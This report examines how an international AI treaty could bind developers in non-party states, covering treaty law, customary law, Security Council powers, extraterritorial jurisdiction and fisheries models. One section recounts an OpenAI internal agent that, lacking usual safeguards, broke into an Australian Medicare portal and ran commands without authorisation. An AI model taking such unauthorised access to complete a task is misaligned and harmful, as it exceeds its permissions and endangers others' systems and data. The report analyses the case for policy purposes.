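# Designing international AI treaties that bind non-signatory developers with equal obligations

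## Why an AI treaty must deal with developers outside it

A treaty is an agreement between states that is binding under international law, but only on the states that consent to it. This is a problem for a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI), because companies build nearly all of the most capable systems, and a company can do that work in a state that has not joined. Drafters who want limits on AI to hold worldwide therefore need a lawful way to reach developers outside the treaty and hold them to equal obligations, meaning duties with the same content and standard of proof as those of developers inside it. No AI treaty in force in late 2026 does this.

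### How a treaty comes to bind

Governments negotiate a treaty and then sign it, which makes their states signatories. Some treaties bind on signature alone, but most large multilateral ones also require ratification, the formal act of consent. Until a signatory ratifies such a treaty, its only duty is not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. In many countries the legislature has to approve ratification first, so a government can sign in good faith and still fail to ratify.

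A treaty usually enters into force once a set number of states have ratified it. From then on, the states that have ratified are parties, and the main duties apply to them. Every other state is a non-party, whether or not it signed. A badly chosen condition for entry into force can delay a treaty for decades. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has still not entered into force, because it requires ratification by 44 named states with nuclear technology and several of them have not ratified. If an AI treaty required ratification by every state with a leading AI company, any one of those states could likewise prevent it from entering into force.

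Treaties place duties on states, not companies. A party carries out those duties through its national law, for example by passing a statute that requires a licence for certain AI training, gives inspectors a right of entry and sets penalties. Courts in some countries apply certain treaty provisions directly, but rules this detailed would almost always need legislation. If a state ratifies the treaty but passes no law, the state is in breach while its companies remain legally free to carry on as before.

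### Four meanings of "non-signatory"

People who speak of "non-signatory developers" may have any of four situations in mind, and the law differs in each.

- A company works in a state that never signed. Under the third-state rule, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent, so the state owes nothing and has no treaty duty to pass on to the company.
- A company works in a state that signed but did not ratify. From a distance this state looks committed. The United States signed the nuclear test ban in 1996, the Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and the treaty's main duties have never bound the country. An AI company in the same position could lawfully ignore the treaty.
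- A company works in a party state. It signs nothing, because companies do not sign treaties, yet national law holds it to the treaty's standards. Calling it a non-signatory is accurate and misleading at once.
- A company declines a voluntary code. When six technology executives signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting and did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Declining a code gives no exemption from statute: a company that refuses the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI still has to obey the EU's AI Act.

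An outside developer is a company or state laboratory that builds AI under the jurisdiction of a state that is not party to the treaty, whether that state never signed or signed without ratifying. A company that declines to sign a code is a non-signing company, and its own government can bind it by turning the code into law. That remedy is not available for an outside developer, because its government has not agreed to the rules.

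### Who builds frontier AI, and where

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Training adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well on a vast body of data. Engineers measure the arithmetic this takes, called training computation, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

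A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens then needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP). AI chips are processors that do very many of these operations at once. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100, then 10,000 chips finish training in about 17 days, and 100 chips need nearly five years. Treaty proposals focus heavily on chips because a developer without a large number of them can know exactly how to build a frontier model and still be unable to do it in useful time.

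Few companies make these chips. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the supply chain in an essay defending its proposed agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all of them. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that etch the circuits. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory the chips need.

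Computing capacity is nearly as concentrated. In *AI race needs a brake pedal*, a September 2026 opinion article in the Korea Times, Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, puts the American share of world AI computing capacity at roughly 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at about 5 percent. He gives no source or measurement date, so the figures indicate little more than orders of magnitude. Among the leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American, and their best-known foreign rivals, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are Chinese.

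Given those shares, a treaty without the United States would leave out three quarters of the world's capacity. A treaty with the United States but without China would leave out about a seventh, along with the second-largest group of developers. The outside developer of most concern may therefore be one of the world's largest AI companies, protected by a great power. A drafter who plans only for a secret laboratory in a small, isolated state will be prepared only for the easier case.

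National shares also omit some cross-border use of computing power. Chinese organisations rent computing power in data centres abroad, which the US Commerce Department moved to restrict in November 2026 (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By renting, a developer in a country outside the treaty can train a model on machines in a country that has joined it.

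### What an outside developer can do to a treaty

The most obvious harm is that a developer outside the treaty could build a dangerous capability that the parties have agreed not to develop. The treaty would then fail to prevent the danger, and its inspectors could not visit the developer responsible.

MIRI holds an extreme version of this view. It argues that superintelligence built with present methods would lead to human extinction wherever it appeared, so one project outside the treaty could make every party's restraint useless. It adds that partial membership can favor the reckless, because only the cautious slow down. A leading country that halted alone would gain little, because the country in second place would catch up and carry on.

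The problem remains even if one rejects the extinction premise. A treaty against releasing models that can break into computer networks also fails if an outsider releases one, because network attacks cross borders. The failure is worse the closer the outsider is to the frontier. MIRI itself thinks a state short of chips would need many years of research into better algorithms to overcome a chip-rich coalition (the parties acting together towards non-parties).

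A state outside the treaty can weaken it even without a strong AI developer of its own. Researchers may move there, and so few people can advance frontier AI that a handful of departures would matter. MIRI also warns that a party might secretly place forbidden research in an unmonitored state outside the treaty, and that this possibility alone would erode trust among the parties.

Developers outside the treaty can also weaken political support for it among the parties. Safety testing and inspections cost money. A competitor outside the treaty avoids those costs and can charge less, or can sell a more capable product that the treaty forbids its rivals to make. The companies that lose business then press their governments to leave the treaty or never to join. Governments must also pay to monitor non-parties, and in a treaty's early years there are many non-parties to monitor and few parties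 to share the cost. MIRI expects this to deter small countries most. A party may also stop complying and join the race if it sees an outside project nearing success and doubts that anyone can stop it.

This competitive harm depends on much weaker assumptions than the first harm. It requires only compliance costs and customers who are free to buy elsewhere, not a catastrophe. MIRI doesn't estimate what compliance would cost or how many sales companies would lose because of it. If the costs were small compared with the price of frontier training, companies would have less reason to lobby against membership.

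The two harms compound each other. A government deciding whether to join compares the danger its own restraint would remove with the cost of compliance and the business it would lose. A strong outside developer means that restraint removes less danger and loses more business. The two harms can also come from different companies. A laboratory with many chips and no foreign customers can build the forbidden system without taking sales from anyone, while a company selling cheap, fairly ordinary models can take many sales in the parties' markets without coming near the frontier. Shutting a developer out of those markets hurts the seller but may not affect the laboratory. If the coalition withholds chips instead, the laboratory is likely to be hurt and the seller may not be.

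### The diplomatic position in late 2026

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China, which have about nine tenths of the computing capacity on Miailhe's figures, announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In both statements, the purpose of the dialogue is to "exchange views", which commits neither side to any limit on what its companies build. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would call for use of the channel or what each side would have to report. Trump had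 written before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

Trump and President Xi Jinping followed up when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he announced a narrower result, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for closer coordination against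 AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

No written statement from the talks includes the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted. The understanding resembles one from November 2024, in which the two countries agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. Both are political commitments about how armed forces use AI, and neither places a duty on developers. The presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

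The White House accord of 29 September does concern developers. Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies undertake to monitor their models' capabilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the whole process. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* stresses that it is not a new law. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an invitation to the companies to police themselves. If one of the six dismissed its auditor, the accord would give no court or regulator grounds to act. Miailhe argues that voluntary steps of this sort are the realistic way to binding rules,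 and the text allows that its measures may later become law, but it obliges no one to take that step.

Events at the United Nations the same month produced warnings about AI but no legal obligations. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, lists what happened in the General Assembly's opening week. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were failing. Finland and Norway led 22 countries in a declaration that AI must stay under human control, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI company Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. The declaration has political weight but, unlike a treaty, does not legally bind even those 22 countries. Trump told the Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, and VOA reported that he again opposed "any form of globalist regulation" in November,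 at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The United States, which has the largest share of the world's frontier developers, has thus said in advance that it intends to stay outside such a treaty.

The autumn's clearest example of binding law was a unilateral US measure. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, aimed at Chinese customers of foreign data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but the rules did not need Chinese consent because they legally bind the companies that supply the computing power.

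## Which legal routes reach a state or company that has not agreed

The November rules put no duty on the Chinese developers who rent the computing power. A coalition needs a legal basis besides its own treaty to bind an outside developer or the state that governs it. International law offers several bases, but most still depend on somebody's consent.

### The third-state rule and written acceptance

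The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for making, interpreting and ending treaties. It has been in force since 1980 and has 119 parties. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it has long treated much of the convention as a statement of law that binds every state, including non-parties. Under the third-state rule in Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state (a non-party) without its consent. A clause requiring "all developers worldwide" to observe a training limit would therefore have no legal force in a non-party, even if 150 other states had ratified it.

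Article 35 makes an exception when the parties intend a provision to create an obligation for the outsider and the outsider expressly accepts that obligation in writing. Attending meetings or following the rules is not enough. The statute of the International Criminal Court, for example, lets a non-party accept the court's jurisdiction by lodging a declaration. Ukraine did so in 2014 and 2015, about ten years before it became a party.

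A government that cannot join a treaty might still accept duties under it in writing. In the United States, a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, but presidents conclude many other international agreements without one. A president might therefore accept only a treaty's rules on incident reporting, for example. Congress would probably still have to pass a law before those rules bound American companies.

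Under Article 37 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, once a non-party state has accepted an obligation, changing or revoking it requires the consent of both the parties and that state, unless they have agreed otherwise. If the parties later lower a compute threshold for AI, the non-party may remain bound only to the old one. The non-party also cannot leave on its own, so the commitment could be harder to escape than membership in a treaty with an ordinary withdrawal clause. The form of acceptance should include terms for both updating and exit, or few governments will sign it.

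Under Article 36, a treaty can offer non-parties a right to some benefit. Their assent is presumed, but a state that uses the benefit must meet the conditions attached. For example, a coalition could offer every state access to a shared store of safety research, provided that the state protects it from theft. Neither article binds a government that does not want the duty or the benefit.

### A public promise by one state

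A state can also bind itself without a treaty. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and his ministers announced that the 1974 tests would be France's last in the atmosphere. In its *Nuclear Tests* judgments of December 1974, the ICJ held that these statements bound France because it had made them publicly and intended to be bound. No other state had to accept the promise or give anything in return.

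The judges added that they would read such promises narrowly where they limit a state's freedom of action. France moved its tests underground, and when New Zealand tried to reopen its case in 1995, the ICJ refused because the earlier judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests. A government could evade an AI promise in the same way. If it promised to allow no training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, the promise would not cover several smaller runs whose results a developer then combines.

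Loose political language does not bind a state either. In 1986 the ICJ declined to treat a remark by Mali's president to journalists as a binding commitment in a border dispute. By that standard, Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" creates no duty. Bessent's television account of the Shenzhen understanding probably creates none, since he is a finance minister and no written text supports it. The doctrine covers only states, so a promise by OpenAI or Google has only the effect that national contract or consumer law gives it.

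### When a treaty rule becomes custom

Customary international law consists of rules that states generally follow because they regard them as law. These rules bind even states that have not signed a treaty containing them, and Article 38 of the Vienna Convention confirms that a treaty rule can bind non-parties by becoming customary law.

The leading test for when a treaty rule becomes custom comes from *North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969). Germany had signed the 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf but not ratified it. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the convention's method of drawing seabed boundaries bound Germany anyway, and the ICJ disagreed. To become custom, a treaty rule must be able to serve as a general rule of law. State practice must be extensive and virtually uniform, must include the states whose interests the rule specially affects, and must show that states feel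 legally obliged. The process need not take long. The convention let its parties opt out of the boundary rule by making a reservation, which counted against the rule's status as custom.

For an AI treaty, this suggests forbidding reservations to the core duties and stating those duties in general terms. A duty to assess dangerous systems before release could become customary law, but a FLOP figure that a committee revises every year almost certainly could not. The United States and China host nearly all frontier AI developers, so they are the states specially affected by a limit on frontier AI, and other states' practice is unlikely to create a rule against theirs. A state that objects clearly and persistently while a rule is forming also stays exempt from it, and Trump's statements against international AI governance would help the United States claim that exemption.

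There is also very little practice to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention as the only binding international treaty on AI. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions negotiated or signed it, but none took on a duty specific to general-purpose models by doing so.

### What the 2025 climate opinion held about non-parties

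The best recent support for the customary route is the ICJ's (2025) advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*. The court found that states have a customary duty, separate from their duties under the three climate treaties, to prevent significant harm to the climate system. This is a duty of due diligence, so a state must make serious efforts but does not have to guarantee the result. Those efforts include passing laws, regulating private companies and enforcing the rules.

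The judges stated that customary obligations "are the same for all States", whether or not a state has joined the treaties. A non-party that cooperates with the parties in an equivalent way may, in certain instances, count as fulfilling its customary duties. One that does not "has the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies conform to custom. For parties, full compliance with the treaties in good faith suggests, but does not prove, that they substantially comply with custom.

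A state that brings a claim before the ICJ normally has to prove the facts it relies on, but under the climate passage the uncooperative outsider must produce the evidence. This comes close to what equal obligations require, because the outsider has the same duty as the parties and can meet it by behaving as they do. It also makes refusal less attractive to the outsider without treating it as a party. The UN International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* leaves open the separate question of who must prove that a customary rule exists.

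Foster, in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, gives the United States as the example of a country that customary international law will still bind after it leaves the Paris Agreement. Verfassungsblog notes that the United States and Saudi Arabia had argued otherwise.

The ICJ's opinion is not legally binding, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences* notes, though the judges were unanimous. Mayer (2026), in *The ICJ’s application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, finds the content of the duty unclear and sees no concrete way to decide whether a state has met it. He suggests that courts could look for the steps a diligent state would take, such as impact assessments and consistent national targets. If a state repeatedly failed to take them, courts would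 presume a breach unless the state could rebut it. That approach would suit AI reasonably well, because a court can check whether a government has a licensing law much more easily than it can decide how much AI risk is acceptable.

Burri (2025), in *The ICJ’s Opinion on Climate Change*, coded the submissions of 98 states and 13 international organisations. About 80 percent favoured the court's broad approach and about 12 percent opposed it, but the opposing states contain roughly half the world's population. Burri warns that states with high emissions may respond by turning away from climate law altogether. An AI rule backed by a majority of states with no frontier developers would run a greater risk of the same reaction from the states that have them.

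### Whether the reasoning carries over to AI

Part of the ICJ's 2025 reasoning on climate change carries over to AI. The duty to prevent harm is older than environmental law. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), which the ICJ relied on in 2025, the court held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships and killed sailors. A state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The ICJ's method of weighing the probability and severity of a risk together would fit a dangerous AI system. So would its view that a state cannot ignore plausible signs of danger merely because the science is uncertain. According to Völkerrechtsblog, the duty also covers more than direct cross-border harm. Causation might even be simpler than for climate change, since a single model from a single company could do the damage.

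Extending the duty to AI is harder. The judges applied an environmental duty to the climate because the climate is part of the environment, but a hospital's computer network is not. An AI-designed pathogen that spread across borders might fall under the existing duty, but a stolen database or a manipulated election would need a different argument. The closest comparison is cyber law, where states in UN discussions have described due diligence over harmful network activity from their territory as a voluntary norm, so a court would have to justify treating it as binding.

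The burden-shifting passage is the part of the opinion that is hardest to apply to AI. It rests on three widely ratified treaties and decades of practice under them, with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as an agreed scientific baseline. AI has no such treaty practice, and the UN's scientific panel on AI is new. Without a benchmark, nobody can say what "equivalent" cooperation by a non-party would be. A treaty with wide membership could eventually supply one, so this route is more useful for strengthening a successful treaty than for starting one.

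Human rights law offers a possible way around the environmental limit. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a state's duty to protect life covers threats from AI, including a system that has escaped human control, because the duty applies whatever the source of the threat. It cites rulings by the European Court of Human Rights on natural disasters and by the Inter-American Court on damage abroad from activities within a state's territory. But these regional courts have no authority over the United States or China. China has signed but not ratified the main global treaty on civil and political rights, and the United States denies that its duties under that treaty extend beyond its own territory.

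Customary international law today could plausibly require a state to supervise very dangerous AI work, assess its risks and warn others. It does not set a compute threshold or grant a right of inspection. The standard of care rises with a state's means, so a rich state with many chips would have to do more to meet the same duty. A claimant would struggle to get a ruling against the United States or China, because neither accepts the general compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

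### A decision of the Security Council

The UN Security Council can bind nearly every state at once. UN members agreed in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, so a state that rejects an AI treaty could still owe duties under a Council resolution. Under Article 103, those duties prevail over conflicting treaties.

The model is Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously in 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and smugglers. It requires all states, including those that never joined the weapons treaties, to prohibit non-state actors from making or acquiring such weapons, to secure the relevant materials, and to control exports. An AI version could require every state to criminalise unlicensed training above a set threshold and to keep records of large chip clusters.

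Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or entity not acting under the lawful authority of any state. If an AI resolution copied that definition, a government could exempt any laboratory it chose by licensing it, and the ban would not cover state laboratories at all. The duty would therefore have to apply to all developers, public and private.

Under Resolution 1540, states report to a committee that offers help and encouragement but cannot punish them, and each government decides for itself what counts as an "appropriate effective" law. Some states objected in 2004 that the Council was acting as a world legislature, when its job is to respond to particular threats to peace. An AI resolution would revive that objection, and its sponsors would first need the Council to find a threat to peace.

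The veto is the main limit on using the UN Security Council to bind states that have not agreed. A resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom) can block it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's draft treaty, borrows a procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention for bringing serious cases to the Council. If a case concerned an American or Chinese developer, the developer's home country could veto any binding response. The route would be useful if the United States and China had already agreed on limits for themselves. They could then put those limits to the Council and, if the other three permanent members did not object, extend them to nearly every other state without waiting for 190 ratifications.

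### National law that reaches abroad

Each party can also act through its own law. International law allows a state to regulate what happens in its territory, what its own citizens and companies do abroad, and, more controversially, foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home. None of this requires the consent of the developer's home state.

Governments already apply their laws to foreign companies and to conduct abroad. The United States prosecutes American companies for bribing officials overseas. In 2022 it began requiring its citizens, wherever they lived, to obtain a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. American and European competition authorities punish foreign cartels that raise prices in their markets. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign providers that place models on the EU market. A treaty could require every party to use these powers in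 the same way, so that developers did not face a different version of the rule in each country.

A state may pass a law about conduct in another country, but it may not enforce that law by sending police or inspectors there without the country's permission. The Permanent Court of International Justice drew this distinction in the *Lotus* case in 1927, and it still holds. In practice, a treaty party can fine a foreign developer only if the developer has money, staff or customers within its reach. The developer's home state may also forbid compliance. Under rules issued in 2021, China's commerce ministry can order Chinese companies not to comply with foreign laws it considers unjustified.

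A party cannot prosecute a developer it cannot identify, and Chesterman (2021) warns in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* that it may be impossible to connect a harmful AI system to any particular jurisdiction. Countermeasures and force are responses to the breach of a duty and do not create the duty itself.

### The fisheries precedent for equal duties without membership

The closest existing model for equal obligations is a law-of-the-sea treaty, the 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement, which covers fish that migrate between national waters and the high seas. Regional organisations set catch limits and equipment rules for these fish. A vessel from a country outside the organisation could once ignore the limits and still benefit from everyone else's restraint, much as a developer outside an AI treaty could.

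Article 8 of the agreement removes that advantage by giving access to the fish only to states that belong to the regional organisation or agree to apply its conservation measures. Under Article 17, a state that does neither must not let its vessels fish for those stocks.

Regional organisations have made cooperation by non-members a formal status. A country can apply to be a cooperating non-member of the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission, which manages most of the world's tuna. It promises to follow the rules, supplies catch data, and renews its application regularly. The commission decides what fishing the country may do. Panama and Vietnam have both held the status. Regular renewal would be valuable in an AI treaty because the coalition could review a state's conduct before renewing its benefits.

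The agreement is still subject to the third-state rule. It binds states that have ratified it, even if they have not joined a particular regional organisation. Members rely on persuasion, closed ports and trade restrictions to influence a state that has accepted neither. A state can also join a regional organisation without ratifying the agreement. China has signed but not ratified it, but must follow the Pacific commission's measures because it is a member of that body. An AI treaty could copy this two-layer structure, with a broad agreement containing a simple access rule and a smaller technical body that sets the standards. States might ratify the broad agreement long before they were willing to join the technical body.

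The comparison has another weakness. No state owns the high seas, and the law of the sea already obliges countries that fish there to cooperate on conservation, but a developer trains its model on a state's own territory, possibly with that state's own electricity and chips. The coalition can deny the developer access only to things its members control, such as their customers, chips and data centres. The fisheries rule will therefore work only on outside developers that need those things.

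### What "fishing entities" offer Taiwan

Taiwan poses a problem for any treaty that depends on chips. It is not a UN member, most governments do not recognise it as a state, and it cannot join treaties that are open only to states. Nearly every government could join such a treaty and TSMC's factories there could still have no clear legal duty under it.

Fisheries negotiators faced the same difficulty, because Taiwan has one of the largest distant-water fleets. The Fish Stocks Agreement extends its rules to "fishing entities", a term chosen to include Taiwan without calling it a state. The convention that created the Pacific tuna commission goes further by letting a fishing entity accept the whole regime in a written instrument, then take part in decisions and go to binding arbitration over disputes. Taiwan did this and participates as "Chinese Taipei", alongside China. Accepting fisheries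 rules has also exposed Taiwan to penalties. In 2005, the Atlantic tuna commission sharply cut Taiwan's bigeye quota after finding serious violations by its fleet.

An AI treaty could include a similar clause for "chip-producing entities". Taiwan would commit in writing to report its chip output, record the buyers and admit inspectors to its factories. Taiwan can be inspected without being recognised as a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency still inspects its nuclear facilities, although Taiwan lost its place in the agency in the early 1970s.

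The difficult part would be getting China to agree. China tolerated the arrangement for tuna, but chip factories are worth far more and matter to both sides' armed forces. If the treaty did not address Taiwan, China could claim that its own ratification covered Taiwan and that it should represent the factories, and Taiwan would refuse. Drafters should settle the clause while China is negotiating its entry. If they cannot, Taiwan could copy the treaty's rules into its own law. That would bind TSMC just as firmly, but other countries would have no treaty right to insist on it.

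### A laboratory that moves to a non-party

Suppose a laboratory in a state that has joined the treaty objects to a new training limit. Its founders set up a company in a state that has not joined, move there with most of the researchers and the model's parameters, and continue their work on rented machines.

Territorial powers are strongest before a laboratory leaves the party's territory. The party can require a licence to export the parameters or specialised chips, and can demand notice of a transfer. After the move, territorial law no longer covers the laboratory's work itself, but it still covers any machines the laboratory rents in a party state.

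Jurisdiction based on nationality extends a little further. If the new company is a subsidiary, the party can hold the parent responsible for it. If the founders cut that tie, the party has a weaker claim to jurisdiction, because international law generally gives a company the nationality of the state where it is incorporated. The researchers keep their citizenship, and a law like the American licence rule of 2022 could forbid them to do the work. Such a law would most affect those who own property at home or hope to return, and it would not bind their foreign colleagues. Extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and the new host has not made it one.

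The host state could accept the treaty's duties in writing or make a binding public promise. It has little reason to do either if it invited the laboratory because it hoped to profit from looser rules. Customary international law might require it to supervise dangerous work, but not to apply the training limit that the laboratory moved to avoid. A Security Council resolution would be much stronger if no permanent member protected the host and the text did not exempt licensed laboratories.

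The remaining route is to restrict access. Under a fisheries-style rule, the laboratory would lose access to the coalition's chips, computing services and customers until it or its host applied the treaty's standards. This could be decisive within months for a company that rents its machines, but a laboratory that moved to a great power with its own chips could last much longer.

### The OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

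A June 2026 case provides a test of these routes for cross-border harm. OpenAI had given a research task on medical spending to an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health body, the agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, dates the intrusion to the early hours of 19 June in eastern Australia. It was still 18 June in California, which probably explains the earlier date in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

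The damage was small. According to OpenAI's notice, the agent ran commands on the server without a password, read internal program files and created a small test file, and the company found no evidence of access to patient records. The government was angrier about the delay. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not write to the Australian agency until 10 September, when it used a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports 84 days between the breach and the notice. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

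If a treaty had required developers to report such intrusions within three days, and Australia had joined it but the United States had not, OpenAI would have owed nothing under it. That would have changed only if the United States had accepted the reporting duty in writing or publicly promised to impose it. OpenAI's own timetable promises public disclosure within six business days for incidents that are ready and twelve for those needing a minor investigation, but the *Nuclear Tests* doctrine does not apply to a company's promise. A Security Council resolution would have required the United States at least to abstain.

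Customary international law helps little here. Australia would have to show that the United States knew, or should have known, that a company on its territory was causing the intrusion, but even OpenAI did not record it until August. The harm may also have been too slight to count as significant. The climate opinion refers to a duty to notify and consult other states about serious risks, but that duty falls on governments and arises from planned activities, and the intrusion was an accident.

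Effects jurisdiction is much more promising, because the server was in Australia. Australian computer-crime law covers acts abroad whose results occur in the country. But the basic offence requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, and OpenAI maintains that its models acted in ways it did not intend. Prosecutors would have to show that the company or its staff had that intent and knowledge. In October the government was still considering whether the hack had broken Australian law, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A new statute could avoid the need to prove intent and knowledge by making developers strictly liable for failing to report an intrusion.

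Australia also has practical influence over OpenAI that it would lack over a hidden laboratory, because OpenAI has customers and a local team there. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Australia to appear before the parliamentary inquiry and said the company would welcome mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents. A reporting duty under Australian law could therefore bind OpenAI without any decision in Washington. Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not disclosed it. A less candid developer could have broken the same law without anyone in Australia knowing there was a case to bring.

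### The routes compared

| Route | Who is bound | Whose consent is needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written acceptance under Article 35 | The non-party that accepts | That state's, in writing, with the parties' intention | The government that refused to join must still agree |
| Unilateral declaration | The state that makes it | That state's alone | Courts read it narrowly, and it brings no inspections |
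| Customary law | All states except persistent objectors | No single state's, but the practice of leading AI states counts heavily | No specific AI rule exists yet |
| Security Council decision | All UN members | Nine Council members, with no veto | The United States or China can block it |
| Jurisdiction over territory | Anyone operating in a party state | None from the developer's home state | It no longer covers the work once a laboratory leaves |
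| Jurisdiction over nationals abroad | A party's citizens and companies | None from the host state | The party cannot enforce its law on foreign soil |
| Jurisdiction over effects | A foreign developer whose conduct causes harm in a party state | None from the developer's home state | It depends on detection, proof and assets within reach |
| Access in return for applying the rules | The state, entity or developer that takes the access | Theirs, as the price of access | It has no hold on those who can do without |

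## Choosing an existing framework and writing obligations for all parties

If a coalition wants outside developers to follow its rules in return for access, it must first write those rules and apply them to its own developers. Drafters usually build on existing treaties or treaty models. They can add a protocol (a supplementary treaty) to an existing treaty, copy the structure of a working regime into a new one, or write a framework convention, which sets general duties and institutions and leaves the details to later protocols.

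### Protocol, copy or framework

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Singapore proposed a framework convention and Türkiye a UN convention, according to [Re]Group Playbook's *Look to the Skies*. Germany and Singapore also called for mandatory testing and incident reporting. The declaration on human control led by Finland and Norway, now backed by more than 30 countries, urges states to build on existing UN mechanisms while they explore whether AI needs a new institution. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) treats the AI companies' own warnings as a reason for urgent legal work.

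A protocol can be the fastest option because the meetings, staff and voting rules are already in place, but the record is mixed. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons was designed to take protocols on particular weapons. In 1995 its parties adopted one banning blinding lasers, after less than two years of preparatory talks. They have discussed autonomous weapons under the same convention and consensus rule since 2014 without adopting a protocol. Goldberg discusses the latest setback with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. Several armies expect to depend on autonomous weapons, whereas none depended on blinding lasers. Frontier AI resembles autonomous weapons in this respect, so using an existing forum would probably not save much time.

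Framework conventions vary just as widely in how soon binding limits follow. States concluded a framework convention on the ozone layer in 1985, and the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits, was in force by the start of 1989. They concluded the climate convention in 1992, but the Kyoto Protocol, which set the first binding emission targets, did not enter into force until 2005.

Copying an existing regime saves drafting time but very little bargaining time. Diplomats worked on the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade before it opened for signature in 1993. An AI treaty could borrow its clauses quickly, but governments would still have to agree on what to prohibit. Drafters also risk copying the wrong thing. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a study of treaty design from the Institute for Law & AI, Villalobos and Maas criticize many proposals for AI institutions for resting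 on light analogies and neglecting the design of the treaty itself.

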